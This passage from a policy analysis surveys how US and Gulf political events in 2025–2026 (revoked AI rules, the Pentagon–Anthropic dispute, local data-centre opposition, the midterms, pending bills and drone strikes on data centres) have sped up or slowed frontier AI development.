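The security argument also supports some policies much better than others. Keeping advanced chips from China and protecting models from theft preserve the lead without making any developer skip a safety test. Repealing safety rules helps only if complying with them would take long enough to decide the race. If Chinese progress did not depend on American models, a single two-month halt for testing would still leave five months of a seven-month lead. A two-month halt for every new generation of models would use up the lead by the fourth generation.

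## Political disruption around AI since 2025

No country that builds frontier AI has yet had a coup, revolution or government collapse, so claims about how one would affect AI still rest on theory and history. The disruption since 2025 has been milder. A new president revoked his predecessor's AI rules, the US Defense Department had a dispute with a supplier, voters turned against data centres, and a war in the Gulf damaged a few of them. These events show which parts of AI development politics can easily affect, but not what a severe crisis would do. An event counts here as amplifying if it sped up development or weakened precautions, and as dampening if it slowed development or strengthened precautions.

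### Revoked rules

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report to the government. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to disclose the training, describe how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

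The order never required developers to wait for permission, so ending it saved companies some paperwork but almost no time. It also made officials less able to notice when developers skipped precautions, so the reversal probably had an amplifying effect, though a weak one. Since January 2026, a California law has filled part of the gap by requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

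State rules can change just as abruptly. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The old law mainly covered decisions such as hiring and lending, so the change matters little to a race to superintelligence.

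### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that AI suppliers allow every lawful use. He threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

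Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. That same night, OpenAI revealed an agreement to supply models for classified military networks. Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted the department's language about lawful purposes. Within days, OpenAI amended the terms on surveillance after criticism.

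Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. Anthropic obeyed the orders while challenging them in court, so the dispute never called the state's ability to govern into question. It would have come much closer to doing so if Hegseth had tried to use legal powers to take control of Claude.

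A rival took the work within hours, so the dispute increased the competitive pressure against limits on military use. Other developers now know that if they refuse a powerful customer, they can expect a competitor to step in. But refusing also brought Anthropic some benefit, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart that weekend, and the dispute did not stop the company's stock market listing in November. There is no sign that the dispute changed how fast either company trained new models.

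### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition has affected far more data centre projects than any federal decision has. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). Developers looking for land moved deeper into rural areas, where conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups jointly opposed data centres over water, pollution and the loss of farmland.

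Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, has kept the best-known national count of data center projects blocked or delayed by opposition. It counted $18 billion blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, then a combined $98 billion in the following three months. Widely repeated figures for early 2026 are higher, at 75 projects worth $130 billion.

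Such totals exaggerate the loss of computing power because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones and count the full announced cost of both. Companies also apply to build the same project in more than one place. Kern (2026) notes in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that Texas now requires companies to disclose duplicate requests.

More than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans on data centres before the November 2026 midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and supported new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. A Kansas measure bans, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers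 on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Many of the measures are more limited than a ban. Some last only 180 days, and others apply only to sites that draw more than about 25 megawatts, which exempts ordinary data centres but not the huge campuses that AI developers want. State law may also protect projects that already have approval.

The opposition slows AI development overall, but it doesn't affect every developer equally. National Law Review points out that limits on new construction make existing data centres more valuable. Companies that already control plenty of computing power may therefore lose less than newcomers, which could widen their lead. Some projects will also move to more welcoming states or to other countries, which would change the location of AI training more than its timing.

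### Two pauses in Texas

Texas is the most important test, because it accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called the state the "epicenter of AI development", ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the grid. In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group review of large users and its approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

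According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, only the second pause has publicly ended. The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due. By 28 November there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Both pauses also had gaps. Within days of Abbott's September order, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report that Kern cites, although Abbott's office said no permits had been approved. The pause on grid connections matters less to data centres with their own power plants, because they need the grid less.

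ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts in its queue, over five times the grid's record demand. In September it excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first review. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had already said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and developers lose little when a pause affects projects that exist only on paper.

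Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium on new data-center permits until the legislature passed new rules. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and the legislature sits until May. *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* (Zeitlin) cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has 25 gigawatts of projects under construction, another 4.6 with permits, and about 90 that are only announced or under study. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* (Energy News Beat).

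If she leaves those alone, nearly 30 gigawatts can go ahead, about 48 times the capacity Oracle had delivered by September at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. A moratorium would mostly reduce the computing power available later in the decade. If a takeoff came in 2027 or 2028, developers would be using data centres that already exist or are now under construction.

Investors could slow data-centre construction sooner than permit restrictions would. In the days after the elections, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell by almost 19% and Oracle's by 9%. If investors demand higher returns, companies may cancel projects that regulators have not restricted. Investors were also worried about rising borrowing costs that week, so the elections don't fully explain the falls.

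### Protests and violence

Most opponents of AI have used public hearings, lawsuits and peaceful protests, but a few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The attacker left a note opposing data centres. Later that month a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then made threats at OpenAI's offices. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

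These were crimes by individuals, not mass unrest, and apparently neither the city nor OpenAI changed its plans because of them. Their effect on the race is unclear. Fear of attack might discourage local officials from approving projects. It could equally lead developers to hide where they work and what they are building, which would make a future agreement harder to verify.

### What the polls asked

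Americans are much surer that they don't want a data centre nearby than that the issue of AI should decide their vote. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 76% of voters in an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterms said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The AP Voter Poll found about the same share. Surveys of the wider public earlier that year found similar opposition, at roughly 70% in a Gallup poll published in May and 75% in one published in August by the news site Heatmap.

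Newspapers often repeated another NBC figure, that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Only 23% called them crucial, and the other 33% called them a major factor. The AP poll also found that about a quarter of voters considered data centres crucial, well below the shares for corruption or the cost of living.

People can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill without having a view on superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults on the subject. It found that 64% thought either that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Roussel and colleagues report that in 2023 about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause, and that 43% in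 a YouGov poll that year were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition between the United States and China, surveyed 3,128 adults about the tradeoff between AI safety and speed. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI quickly, even if that meant fewer rules. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of them wanted both the rules and the lead.

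None of these polls randomly assigned respondents to a question that mentioned China or one that didn't, so they can't show whether the China argument used by opponents of regulation in Washington would change many minds. Support for a slowdown could fall sharply if people believed that only their own country would slow down, or barely change if they distrusted the AI companies more than they feared China.

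### AI money in the midterms

The rivalry between AI companies extended to the midterm elections through two networks of political groups. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules, while Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter ones. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

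Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more persuasive. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Crypto companies supplied much of the groups' money, so these losses don't isolate the AI industry's influence.

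The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against him, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Two others who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats in November.

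Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. But Democrats also won in places where data centres were not a leading issue, and voters had many other complaints about the Republicans.

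Politicians may conclude from the election that supporting data centres is risky, even if the issue decided few races. Before a Republican senator from Ohio lost his election, Republican strategists warned in a memo that if he lost and data centres got the blame, politicians everywhere would avoid them. Of the 34 winning governors Data Center Watch examined, 32 supported tighter rules or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

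The midterms were orderly and scheduled and left the president in office, so they were a mild disruption at most. They dampened the outlook for data centres, because many winners promised to limit them. Their effect on the speed of research at the leading developers is still unclear, since the new Congress doesn't meet until January.

### What the new Congress could do

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would go much further than anything Congress has passed. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. Another proposal would require developers to keep the ability to shut down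 their systems.

The election has already changed the FRONTIER Act. Trahan is adding audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. Members of both parties have also formed a House caucus on AI safety. Its founders plan to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

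Passing a strict law will still be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if every House member votes, 290 representatives, which is 11 senators and about 31 representatives more than the Democrats have. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

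States can act sooner than the federal government. Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose AI safety bill failed in Utah, plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He opposes a proposed federal law that would block state AI rules for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

Congress may also pass a bill that could speed construction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill, which would change federal permitting and protect households against the energy costs of data centres. If it becomes law, anger over electricity bills might end up making power lines easier to build, which would help data centres without making any model safer.

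### Attacks on data centres and threats to chips

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted services for banks and other businesses. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the large Stargate data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

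These strikes showed that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, and that cheap drones can put them out of action. They were part of a wider war and damaged sites that served ordinary cloud customers, so they were not the preventive attacks on a rival's AI project that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The strikes should discourage building in the Gulf, because insurers and investors will charge more for the risk. Their effect on the race as a whole is unclear. Companies could build in the United States instead, but voters there are making that harder.

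Governments have also used the supply of chips as leverage, although nobody has attacked a leading chip factory. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment, and said it would review exports for the most advanced chips case by case. Weeks later, after Trump and Xi met, it suspended the new controls for a year. The threat gave both countries a reason to secure their own supplies. That could make a later cut-off less damaging, but it could also leave the government imposing it with less to lose.

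The scandal at Nvidia could do more to slow Chinese developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied directors. Records released that month showed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200 chips to China.

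The leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban China from buying or remotely using the most advanced chips. This would slow Chinese AI development and widen the American lead, at least until Huawei's chips improved. A harsher ban would give Beijing more reason to invest heavily in those chips.
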